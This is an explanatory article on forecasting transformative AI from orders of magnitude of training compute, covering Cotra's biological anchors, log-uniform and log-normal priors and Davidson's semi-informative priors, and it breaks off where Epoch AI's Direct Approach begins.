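# Forecasting transformative AI from orders of magnitude of training compute

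## What is being forecast, and in what units

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasts use computation to estimate when it will arrive. Developers train an AI model by running many arithmetic operations over data, and since about 2010 models have become more capable in large part because developers have paid for more of these operations. Forecasters therefore estimate how many operations it would take to train a transformative system, and how soon anyone will be able to run that many. Nobody knows the first number to within a factor of a thousand, or even a million, so much of the method deals with that uncertainty.

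Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the method its present form in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). The report used the human brain and biological evolution as guides to the number of operations needed to train transformative AI. Later forecasters have kept its structure but replaced many of its numbers.

### FLOP and orders of magnitude

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP/s, by contrast, means operations per second and measures how fast hardware runs.

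Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the company xAI used 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, or about 8.9×10^11 chip-seconds, to train its model Grok 4. It estimates the total computation at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Dividing that total by the chip-seconds gives an average of roughly 5.6×10^14 FLOP/s per chip. By its estimates, the run also cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. All of these estimates are loose because xAI's public statements are vague.

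An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. The number of OOMs between two amounts is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so a run of 10^28 FLOP is three OOMs larger than a run of 10^25 FLOP. The table places a few well-known models on this scale.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3×10^23 | 0 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5×10^24 | 0.9 |
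| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | 5×10^26 | 3.2 |

Training compute is counted in powers of ten, partly because the amounts are hard to compare on an ordinary scale. If Grok 4's compute were a metre long, GPT-4's would be about four centimetres and GPT-3's little more than half a millimetre. The more important reason is that models tend to improve by a roughly steady amount each time developers multiply the compute by a given factor, whereas adding a fixed number of FLOP matters less as runs grow. Capacity also grows by multiplication. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site could do 23 runs of that size every month.

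The uncertainty is multiplicative too. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Cotra said the model's estimate of the compute needed spans about 22 OOMs. Errors in the table hardly matter against such a range. Developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI infers it from an AI model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about a third of an OOM.

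### What counts as transformative

To check whether a change is "as large as the industrial revolution", forecasters have to put a number on it. Cotra uses a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) uses nearly the same threshold, 30% a year, for what it calls explosive growth. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) dates the arrival of transformative AI to the first year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak, world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its own previous peak, or the number of living humans falls below one billion. The energy criterion is included in case economic statistics miss the change, and the population criterion covers the case where AI transforms the world through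 catastrophe.

All these definitions describe a system's effects and leave open what it is like inside. Cotra told Filan that this was deliberate, since it avoids arguments over whether a program has feelings, or whether there will be one unified program or many. But the definitions are vague about what anyone would be training, and one cannot assign a FLOP count to an economic growth rate. Cotra therefore forecasts a stand-in called a "transformative model", a single trained model that would bring about the transition if people ran many copies of it across the economy. The forecast date is when somebody could afford to train it.

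This proxy can date transformative AI too late or too early. A collection of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written code, might transform the economy before any single model could. Alternatively, the compute might become affordable before developers have the data or training environments to use it. Even after a successful training run, the economic effects would be delayed because firms take time to adopt a technology. According to the 2023 Epoch AI essay, that lag is likely to exceed a year.

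Forecasts that look contradictory sometimes just have different targets. Cotra's target is a little below full human ability. A "virtual human", able to do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person, would be enough to transform the economy, but a model with some gaps and some superhuman strengths might also be enough. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, sets a narrower target called PASTA, which is AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA should arrive some time before growth statistics change, since the growth is supposed to follow from it.

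Weaker milestones need less compute. Cotra thought in 2020 that models trained only on short tasks, using techniques close to those of the day, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the valuable work that people do, such as customer service and routine coding. A transformation may require training on longer tasks, which would take much more compute. For a model of roughly brain-like size, Cotra's median is about 10^31 FLOP if training can give the model feedback after seconds or minutes of work, and about 10^38 if it can give feedback only after years of work. Developers would take seven years to cover those seven OOMs at one OOM a year, and fourteen years at half an OOM a year.

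A stricter definition of transformative AI pushes the forecast later. If the definition includes automating physical labour, the forecast also depends on robotics, and the 2023 essay shifts some probability away from early dates because general-purpose robotics had made little impressive progress by 2023. The essay argues, however, that automating purely intellectual work would be enough to multiply output, and nearly 40% of jobs in the United States can be done entirely remotely.

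### The compute requirement

The compute requirement is the number of FLOP it would take to train transformative AI using the algorithms of a stated year. The year matters because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Cotra stated the requirement for 2020 algorithms. The 2023 essay centres its estimate near 10^32 FLOP for 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three OOMs.

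The year of the algorithms that a compute requirement assumes is easy to omit, and omitting it leads to errors. Suppose that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, and that a forecaster in 2020 puts the requirement at 10^34 FLOP. Three years of progress divide it by 27, to about 4×10^32. A second forecaster who says 10^32 in 2023 seems to disagree by two OOMs, but 1.4 of those come from the difference in year. A worse mistake is to take a requirement stated for 2023 algorithms and then credit developers with the efficiency gains made since 2020, which counts three years of progress twice.

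The definition describes a thought experiment about how large the training run would have to be if methods were frozen at those of a given year and chips were unlimited. For some years' methods, no feasible amount of compute may be enough. Cotra partly allowed for this by reserving 10% of the probability for the case where all the biological comparisons fall well short of the true requirement.

### Effective compute

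FLOP alone are a poor guide to which of two models is better. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Recent models also have not kept up the earlier growth in training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier generations of GPT were about two OOMs apart, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI did not use that much. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

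Effective compute corrects for this. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a developer uses ten times as many chips for the same length of time, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute rises thirtyfold. This means the developer can train a model that would have needed thirty times the chips with the old algorithms. Multiplying these gains is the same as adding their OOMs, so the tenfold increase in chips (1 OOM) and the threefold improvement in algorithms (about 0.48 OOMs) total about 1.48 OOMs.

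Forecasters can count algorithmic progress either as growth in developers' effective compute or as a yearly fall in the compute required. The arithmetic is the same, but the first method is simpler because the requirement stays fixed at its reference-year value and only effective compute changes.

A single efficiency number assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every size of run, which is not always true. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Better training data also account for much of the gain that people usually credit to algorithms. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an even bigger problem. It greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing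 level of capability, but somebody has to train the larger model first, so it does little to help reach the new levels that a forecast of transformative AI is about.

### The method in two steps

The forecaster first assigns probabilities to the possible amounts of compute needed to train transformative AI, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and assuming a fixed year's algorithms. The forecaster then projects the frontier, the largest amount of effective compute anyone has yet used to train a model, over the coming years. The probability of transformative AI by a given date is the total probability assigned to requirements at or below the frontier projected for that date.

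A forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that transformative AI requires between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP of training compute, a 15% chance that it requires between 10^28 and 10^29, and a 75% chance that it requires more. If the frontier reaches 10^28 effective FLOP at the end of 2028, the probability of transformative AI by then is 10%. When the frontier reaches 10^29, the probability is 25%, whether that happens in 2029 or in 2040. Two people can agree on this distribution but disagree about when the frontier will reach each level of compute, or the reverse, and it is usually possible to find out which of the two they disagree about.

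Reading off the answer this way assumes that once enough compute is available, somebody promptly uses it and succeeds. Cotra's second step is only to estimate when a developer could afford the training run, not when one will carry it out. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra expected the model to overstate the chances of transformative AI in the near term, when regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could get in the way, and to understate them in the long term, by which time researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

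### Origins and disputes

The idea predates Cotra's report. In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others estimated the computing power of the human brain, extrapolated the falling price of hardware, and expected human-level AI once a brain's worth of computing became cheap, somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that a computer able to run a mind is of little use without the program, and that finding the program takes far more computation than running it. Training is the search for that program, so the report counts training compute. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2050, with roughly an 8% chance before 2030.

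That median now looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, finds that the structure has held up well and attributes most of the error to Cotra badly underestimating algorithmic progress, which she had said in the report was the part that had received the least thought. Other critics objected to the approach itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, distrusted the biological comparisons and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model amounted to an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper.

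In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but still defends the method, only as a way to bound timelines. That seems the right standard. A distribution many OOMs wide cannot identify a year, but it can show which dates a forecaster could rule out only by being unusually confident about the compute requirement.

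## Choosing the shape and range of the distribution

If a forecaster knows only that the compute requirement is above today's largest training runs and probably below some enormous number, giving every number of FLOP the same chance produces a forecast far more confident than that knowledge justifies. For example, 90% of the amounts between 10^26 and 10^38 FLOP lie above 10^37, so an even spread over FLOP puts 90% of the probability in the last OOM and about one chance in a hundred billion in the first.

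### An even spread over the logarithm

The usual remedy is to spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of the requirement, so that every OOM gets the same share. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If the range runs from a to b, the probability density at x FLOP is

p(x) = 1 / (x ln(b/a))

Under a log-uniform distribution from a to b, the density falls as 1/x, but each order of magnitude is ten times as wide as the one below it. The probability that the compute requirement lies between x and 10x is therefore ln 10 / ln(b/a) wherever both values are within the range.

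The main argument for this density is that someone who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should not reach a different conclusion by counting in trillions of FLOP instead of single FLOP. Two equally ignorant people who use different units should therefore write down the same function p and assign the same probability to any given range of compute. That requires p(x) = k p(kx) for every conversion factor k. Setting x to 1 gives p(k) = p(1)/k, so p must be proportional to 1/x.

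Over an unlimited range, though, this density cannot be a probability distribution, because infinitely many OOMs of equal weight add up to an infinite total. The total is still infinite if only the top is cut off, since infinitely many OOMs remain between there and zero. The forecaster therefore has to choose both ends, and the argument about units doesn't determine either. The frontier is a natural lower end, since nobody has trained transformative AI yet. The upper end is a judgement, and the forecast depends heavily on it. The table shows the results for different upper ends when a forecaster spreads 80% of the probability evenly between the frontier and the upper end, and places the other 20% above it.

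| Width of the range | Probability per OOM | Chance that the next three OOMs are enough | OOMs needed to reach a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 13.3% | 40% | 3.75 |
| 12 OOMs | 6.7% | 20% | 7.5 |
| 20 OOMs | 4% | 12% | 12.5 |
| 30 OOMs | 2.7% | 8% | 18.75 |

The near-term probability varies fivefold even though the shape stays the same. Smaller errors in the range matter less. For example, moving the upper end from 12 OOMs to 15 lowers the probability per OOM from 6.7% to 5.3%.

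### The running example and a bell curve

The later calculations all use the 12-OOM row of the table as their example. In that row, 80% of the probability is spread evenly over the 12 OOMs above the frontier, or 6.7% per OOM, and 20% lies beyond them. If the frontier is the 5×10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the range ends at 5×10^38 FLOP. That is a little above 10^38 FLOP, Cotra's median for training on tasks that take years, assuming 2020 algorithms.

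Forecasters usually summarise such a distribution by its median, because the values in the highest few OOMs almost entirely determine the mean and make it misleading. Within the 12-OOM range, the median requirement is a million times the frontier, and the mean is about 36 billion times.

The main alternative to an even spread is a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve over the logarithm of the compute requirement. The table compares the running example with a bell curve that has the same 80% weight, a centre six OOMs above the frontier and a standard deviation of three OOMs. Both forecasters keep the other 20% for requirements beyond the range.

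| OOMs above the frontier | Even spread | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Below the frontier | 0% | 2% |
| 0 to 3 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 to 6 | 20% | 27% |
| 6 to 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 9 to 12 | 20% | 11% |
| Beyond 12 | 20% | 22% |

The two forecasters give the first six OOMs nearly the same total probability, 40% with the even spread and 38% with the bell curve, but the even spread puts more of it early. It gives the first three OOMs almost twice the probability that the bell curve does, and the first OOM more than three times as much (6.7% against 2%). The bell curve also puts 2% on levels that developers have already passed, and a forecaster has to remove that 2% later.

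The even spread suits someone who has reasons for the two ends but none to prefer any level between them. If they have an estimate, here a million times the frontier, and think it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand either way, the bell curve fits better. Such an estimate often comes from multiplying several uncertain factors, such as the size of a model and the amount of data it needs. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and sums of independent errors tend towards a bell curve. Cotra's distribution combines several bell-shaped humps, one for each of her biological comparisons.

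A forecaster who trusts at least one measure of current systems can also justify a peak instead of an even spread. For example, the AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder, a milestone short of transformative AI, from three measures: how much AI already speeds up developers' work, revenue, and the length of the tasks that models can complete. It makes a forecast from each measure and takes a weighted average, giving the most weight to the speed-up.

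### Davidson's semi-informative priors

An even spread needs an upper limit, and a forecaster may have no good reason to pick a particular one. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021), a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, built a family of distributions that need no upper limit. He imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year, this person learns only how much time, research and compute have gone into AI, and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asked what probability of AGI by 2036 this person should have held at the end of 2020.

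Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, which are attempts that each succeed or fail with the same unknown probability. The forecaster estimates that probability from the failures so far. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest way to do this, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). If each year is a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of success in the following year is 1/66. The chance of 16 further failures is 65/81, so AGI has about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

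Davidson thinks this is much too high. Before any trials, the rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, so a forecaster in 1956 using yearly trials would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within one year and 91% within ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure becomes 99%.

The generalised rule replaces the 50% with an input that the forecaster chooses. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

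E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the first-trial probability, the chance of success the forecaster would have given the first attempt before seeing any failures. The parameter v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how strongly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1, because lower values make the estimate fall too far after failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, fifty failures lower the estimate to 1/150 when v is 1 but to 1/600 when v is 0.1. Fifty failures in a row would not be very surprising at those initial odds, so the larger drop is an overreaction.

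The first-trial probability matters most. To choose it for yearly trials, Davidson compares AGI with other achievements. Technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build suggest a value between 1/300 and 1/50. Inventions that transformed work and society suggest less than 1/130. Mathematicians have historically resolved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, which suggests a similar figure. Davidson calls all these arguments weak and settles on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. With v = 1, the central value gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, and the ends of the range give 1.5% and 9%. Sixty-four years of failure lower a sceptic's estimate of 1/1000 only to 1/1064.

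### Counting compute instead of years

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. About 231 such increases make an OOM, whether from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^30 to 10^31. Like the log-uniform distribution, this version expresses uncertainty on a logarithmic scale.

With v = 1, the chance that compute grows by x OOMs from the starting point without producing AGI is M/(M + x), where M is the number of OOMs of growth at which the forecaster originally expected even odds of success. In one variant, Davidson starts at 10^21 FLOP, roughly the computation a human brain does in two weeks, on the view that developers would have to run a brain-sized system for at least that long to debug it. He puts even odds at 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computation in animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution, so M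 is 20. By 2020, GPT-3's training compute was about 2.5 OOMs above the starting point.

The forecast then depends on how much training compute grows. Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall by two OOMs between 2020 and 2036, and that the most expensive training run, up from GPT-3's $4.6 million, would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. Training compute would then grow by about 3.3 or 6.3 OOMs. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 22.5/25.8, or 13%, in the first case and 22% in the second. Davidson also tried three other ways of using compute to forecast AGI.

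| Compute-based version | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability derived from the research-based version | 7% | 13% |
| Even odds at the computation of a 30-year human life, 10^24 FLOP | 9% | 16% |
| Even odds at the computation of evolution, 10^41 FLOP | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, with 20% beyond | 15% | 29% |

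The first row requires an estimate of how much compute a given amount of research is worth. Davidson treats one doubling of all AI research to date as worth about five doublings of compute. He bases this on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, while total research roughly doubled.

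Averaging the rows and both spending assumptions gives 15%, almost four times the 4% from calendar years. Compute was growing quickly, so many trials would take place before 2036. The late starting point in the last two rows also raises the average by discarding most of the failures since 1956. Starting in 1956 with a dollar's worth of computing means counting nearly 18 OOMs of growth without success, which lowers the estimate considerably. Davidson combined versions based on years, research and compute into an overall figure of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

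Developers have already spent more than Davidson's lower case assumed. In 2025, Grok 4 cost nearly five times the assumed amount. It also used 3.2 OOMs more training compute than GPT-3, which is nearly all the growth that the lower case allowed by 2036.

The last row of the table is constructed the same way as the running example. In the current edition of Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson spreads 80% probability evenly over the 20 OOMs from 10^21 to 10^41, or 4% per OOM. Grok 4's level leaves 14.3 of those OOMs ahead, slightly more than the 12 in the running example.

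The log-uniform and semi-informative distributions differ most in how a forecaster should update when more compute fails to produce transformative AI. Under the log-uniform distribution, each OOM that fails raises the chance that the next will be enough, because fewer possibilities remain. In the running example, that chance is 6.7% for the first OOM, 11% for the seventh if the first six fail, and 25% for the twelfth if the first eleven fail. Under semi-informative priors, the chance falls with failure. In the evolution-based version, it is 3.7% for the next OOM above Grok 4 and 3.1% after six more OOMs without success.

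The choice of distribution depends on whether the forecaster has grounds for an upper end to the range. Semi-informative distributions have long tails, so they represent such grounds poorly. In Davidson's example, someone starts at 10^20 FLOP, treats each order of magnitude as a trial and is 90% sure that 10^40 FLOP will be enough. The formula then puts more than half the probability below 10^23 FLOP. Raising the 90% to 95% puts about half the probability below 10^21 FLOP. When the upper end is justified, Davidson recommends a log-uniform distribution and considers a log-normal one reasonable too. Without that justification, he regards the probability that a log-uniform distribution gives each order of magnitude as arbitrary.

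A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the framework useless, arguing that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of criticism by saying that one can judge the resulting distribution directly, without believing in the trials. He expects that other reasonable shapes with the same inputs would change the 2036 probability by less than a factor of two. The form M/(M + x) supports him because it can be stated without trials. But it still requires a value for M, and the comparisons Davidson uses to find one are weak.

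### Even over what?

The argument about units shows that the forecast should not depend on whether forecasters count FLOP singly or by the trillion, but it does not show that FLOP is the right quantity to count. An equally ignorant person could spread the probability evenly over dollars or years, get a different answer, and claim to be just as neutral.

A logarithmic scale mostly removes the problem for dollars. At fixed prices, cost is proportional to compute, so an even spread over OOMs of compute is also an even spread over OOMs of cost. The same is true of anything that varies as a power of compute. For example, if the best model size grows as the square root of training compute, an even spread over 12 OOMs of compute is an even spread over six OOMs of model size.

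A distribution over years is harder to reconcile with one over OOMs. Suppose the frontier advances by one OOM a year for four years and then, as money runs short, by one OOM every four years, so that crossing 12 OOMs takes 36 years. Even if two forecasters agree on this growth path, one who spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 12 OOMs puts 27% on the first four years, while one who spreads it evenly over the 36 years puts 9% there.

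To choose between them, one needs a view about what brings transformative AI closer. If it depends on ideas that arrive at a steady rate whatever the hardware, years are the better variable. Davidson expresses the opposite view in a simple model:

dA/dt = δ (dC/dt) A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, C is the largest training compute so far, δ is a constant, and φ measures whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. If φ is below 1, integrating the equation gives A proportional to C^(1/(1 − φ)). Each 1% increase in compute then improves the technology by a fixed percentage, about 2% if φ is 0.5. If each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, then each 1% increase in compute also has a constant chance of producing it.

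The result depends mostly on that last condition. It fits the way models have improved as compute multiplied, but steady gains on tests need not mean a steady chance of transforming the economy. Counting absolute increases instead can concentrate the probability too narrowly. When Davidson treated each researcher-year as a trial, with research growing exponentially, most of the probability fell in a short period several decades after the start, which is hard to reconcile with deep uncertainty.

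Davidson's results depend heavily on what he counts. His central estimates are 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts research and 15% when he counts compute, and he gives each some weight. He also came to distrust priors supported mainly by simplicity or symmetry, and prefers to base priors on comparisons with past cases.

The objection refutes the claim that a log-uniform distribution is neutral. The record of progress through larger training runs is a better defence of the running example. But that record is evidence about AI, so someone who thinks compute matters less should give the example less weight.

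### Probability beyond the range

In the running example, the last 20% of the probability covers the possibility that the requirement is more than 12 OOMs above the frontier and the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with the reference year's methods.

Without this reserve, a forecaster who spread all 100% over the 12 OOMs, and then saw eleven of them pass without transformative AI, would absurdly have to be certain that the twelfth would bring it. With 20% held back, the probability for the twelfth is the 25% given above. The reserve's share also grows with each OOM that passes without transformative AI, from 20% at the start to a third after six.

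Davidson models the extreme case by giving some initial weight to AGI being impossible. If that weight is 20% and the first yearly trial has a 1/300 chance of success, the weight rises to 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. If the first trial has a 1/10 chance instead, the weight rises to 67%. He takes this as a reason to reject such a high first-trial probability, since 64 years without AGI are not good evidence that it is impossible.

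No formula sets the size of the reserve. Cotra held back 10%, which in the running example would raise the chance for the next three OOMs from 20% to 22.5%. Holding back 40% would lower it to 15%. These differences are small compared with those from changing the width of the range.

The reserve is also not the probability that transformative AI never arrives, because researchers might find a new method that needs far less computation. Transformative AI could then arrive while the frontier is still well inside the 12 OOMs. A distribution over compute doesn't predict when that would happen, so a forecaster who takes the possibility seriously has to estimate it separately.

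## Estimating the compute requirement from brains, evolution and scaling laws

Whether forecasters use an even spread or a bell curve, they must also decide where on the FLOP scale to place the probability. They have based this on biology, on formulas that predict a language model's errors from its size, and on the length of the tasks that models can finish. Cotra's 2020 report is the most detailed attempt based on biology.

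### Cotra's formula

Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. K·P^α is the number of horizons of experience that a model with P parameters needs.

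A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to read three or four words. Running a model at a thousand times human reading speed, rather than at human speed, multiplies its FLOP/s by a thousand but doesn't change its FLOP per subjective second, F, so F can be compared with the brain's FLOP/s. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. She sets F ten times higher, at 10^16, because she expects 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

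Cotra derives the model's parameter count (P) from the FLOP it would perform per second when working at human speed (F). Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. A model with an F of 10^16 would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central estimate is 3×10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

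The effective horizon is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For next-word prediction, this takes almost no time. The horizon can be shorter than the task. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

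For the last term, Cotra uses central values of K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, based on theory and on how the data needs of existing models grow with their size. With α at 0.8, doubling the number of parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%.

Cotra works through the case of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3×10^9 parameters:

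3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

(Cotra's report prints 10^11 instead of 3×10^9 in this line, but only the smaller number gives her answer.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, the training run would cost $200 million. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a model that learns video games.

A brain-sized model needs far more. With 3×10^14 parameters, K·P^α comes to about 6.5×10^14 horizons, or roughly two per parameter. If each horizon lasts about nine hours, or 3.2×10^4 seconds, the total is

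10^16 × 3.2×10^4 × 6.5×10^14 ≈ 2×10^35 FLOP

Cotra uses a probability distribution for each term instead of a single value and gets a median of 3×10^34 for this case. The difference is less than one OOM.

### How long a horizon?

Training compute is proportional to H, and Cotra considers every value of H from one second to several years plausible. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra argues for a long horizon by comparing how models and people learn. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and ordinary training is far less efficient. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players practise for a few. Cotra doubts that researchers can close such a gap with a hand-written learning procedure. She expects them to train a model that develops its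 own way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection produced animals that learn efficiently, but its feedback came only once a generation, after months or years. If training has to do something similar, each data point might also have to span months or years.

Developers may be able to avoid this problem. A human overseer can reward behaviour that is likely to pay off later, as adults praise children for doing homework. Long decisions often consist of short steps of reasoning, which a model can learn one at a time. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones. For example, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers may be able to apply them to large ones.

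The compute these shortcuts save depends on how much long-horizon experience remains necessary. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fraction q of the training data goes to tasks of one second, the same fraction of what remains goes to tasks of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years. This raises the compute requirement by about five OOMs, and nobody in 2020 had a good way to measure q.

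### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra splits the possible horizons into three ranges and treats each as a separate hypothesis, or "anchor". She adds three more anchors based on other biological quantities.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
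| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement higher than under any anchor | – | 10% |

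For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 FLOP. She then adds three OOMs because models need far more data than people do (GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read) and because human artefacts tend to cost three to five OOMs more to make than their natural counterparts. The median rises from 10^27 to 10^28 when she removes levels of compute that developers had already reached without success. She gives this anchor little weight because, if it were right, companies could probably have afforded a transformative model already.

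The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, which then grew into large brains. The human genome is about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the 3×10^14 parameters of a brain-sized network. But a mouse's genome is about the same size. By the anchor's reasoning, the video-game model should have cost a few million dollars instead of $200 million, and researchers had tried that kind of learning without success. Cotra considers this substantial evidence against the anchor.

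Cotra's evolution estimate is the time since neurons appeared multiplied by the total compute animals performed per second. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumes that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Together they performed 10^25 FLOP/s, so the total is 10^41 FLOP. All living humans together perform nearly as much, about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, but large human populations have existed for too short a time to add much to the total.

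Cotra investigated the evolution anchor least, and she knew of errors in both directions. Natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. Both would make her estimate too high, but it also leaves out any computation that preceded true neurons. She kept the median at 10^41 FLOP instead of trying to correct for each error.

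Cotra gives only a 10% chance that even this much compute would not be enough, because training already looks far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than a second's worth of evolution. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50% or more.

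The other weights are looser judgements. She starts from the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it or something needing less compute would work. She divides that 80% according to how plausible she finds each way of needing less compute. She acknowledges that someone else could reasonably divide it differently.

Combining the anchors in these proportions gives the requirement distribution. Anchors with medians below the medium-horizon one have 35% of the weight and higher possibilities have another 35%, so the overall median is close to the medium-horizon anchor's, at 3×10^34 FLOP or somewhat below 10^35.

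Modest changes to the anchor weights barely move the median, but they have more effect on the probability of a low compute requirement. If a forecaster moves ten percentage points of weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one, the median stays within the medium-horizon range, but the chance that 10^31 FLOP is enough rises by about five points. That increase matters a great deal for forecasts of the next few years.

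### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates, without using biology, how much compute it would take to train a language model whose output an expert could not distinguish from a human's over a long stretch of work.

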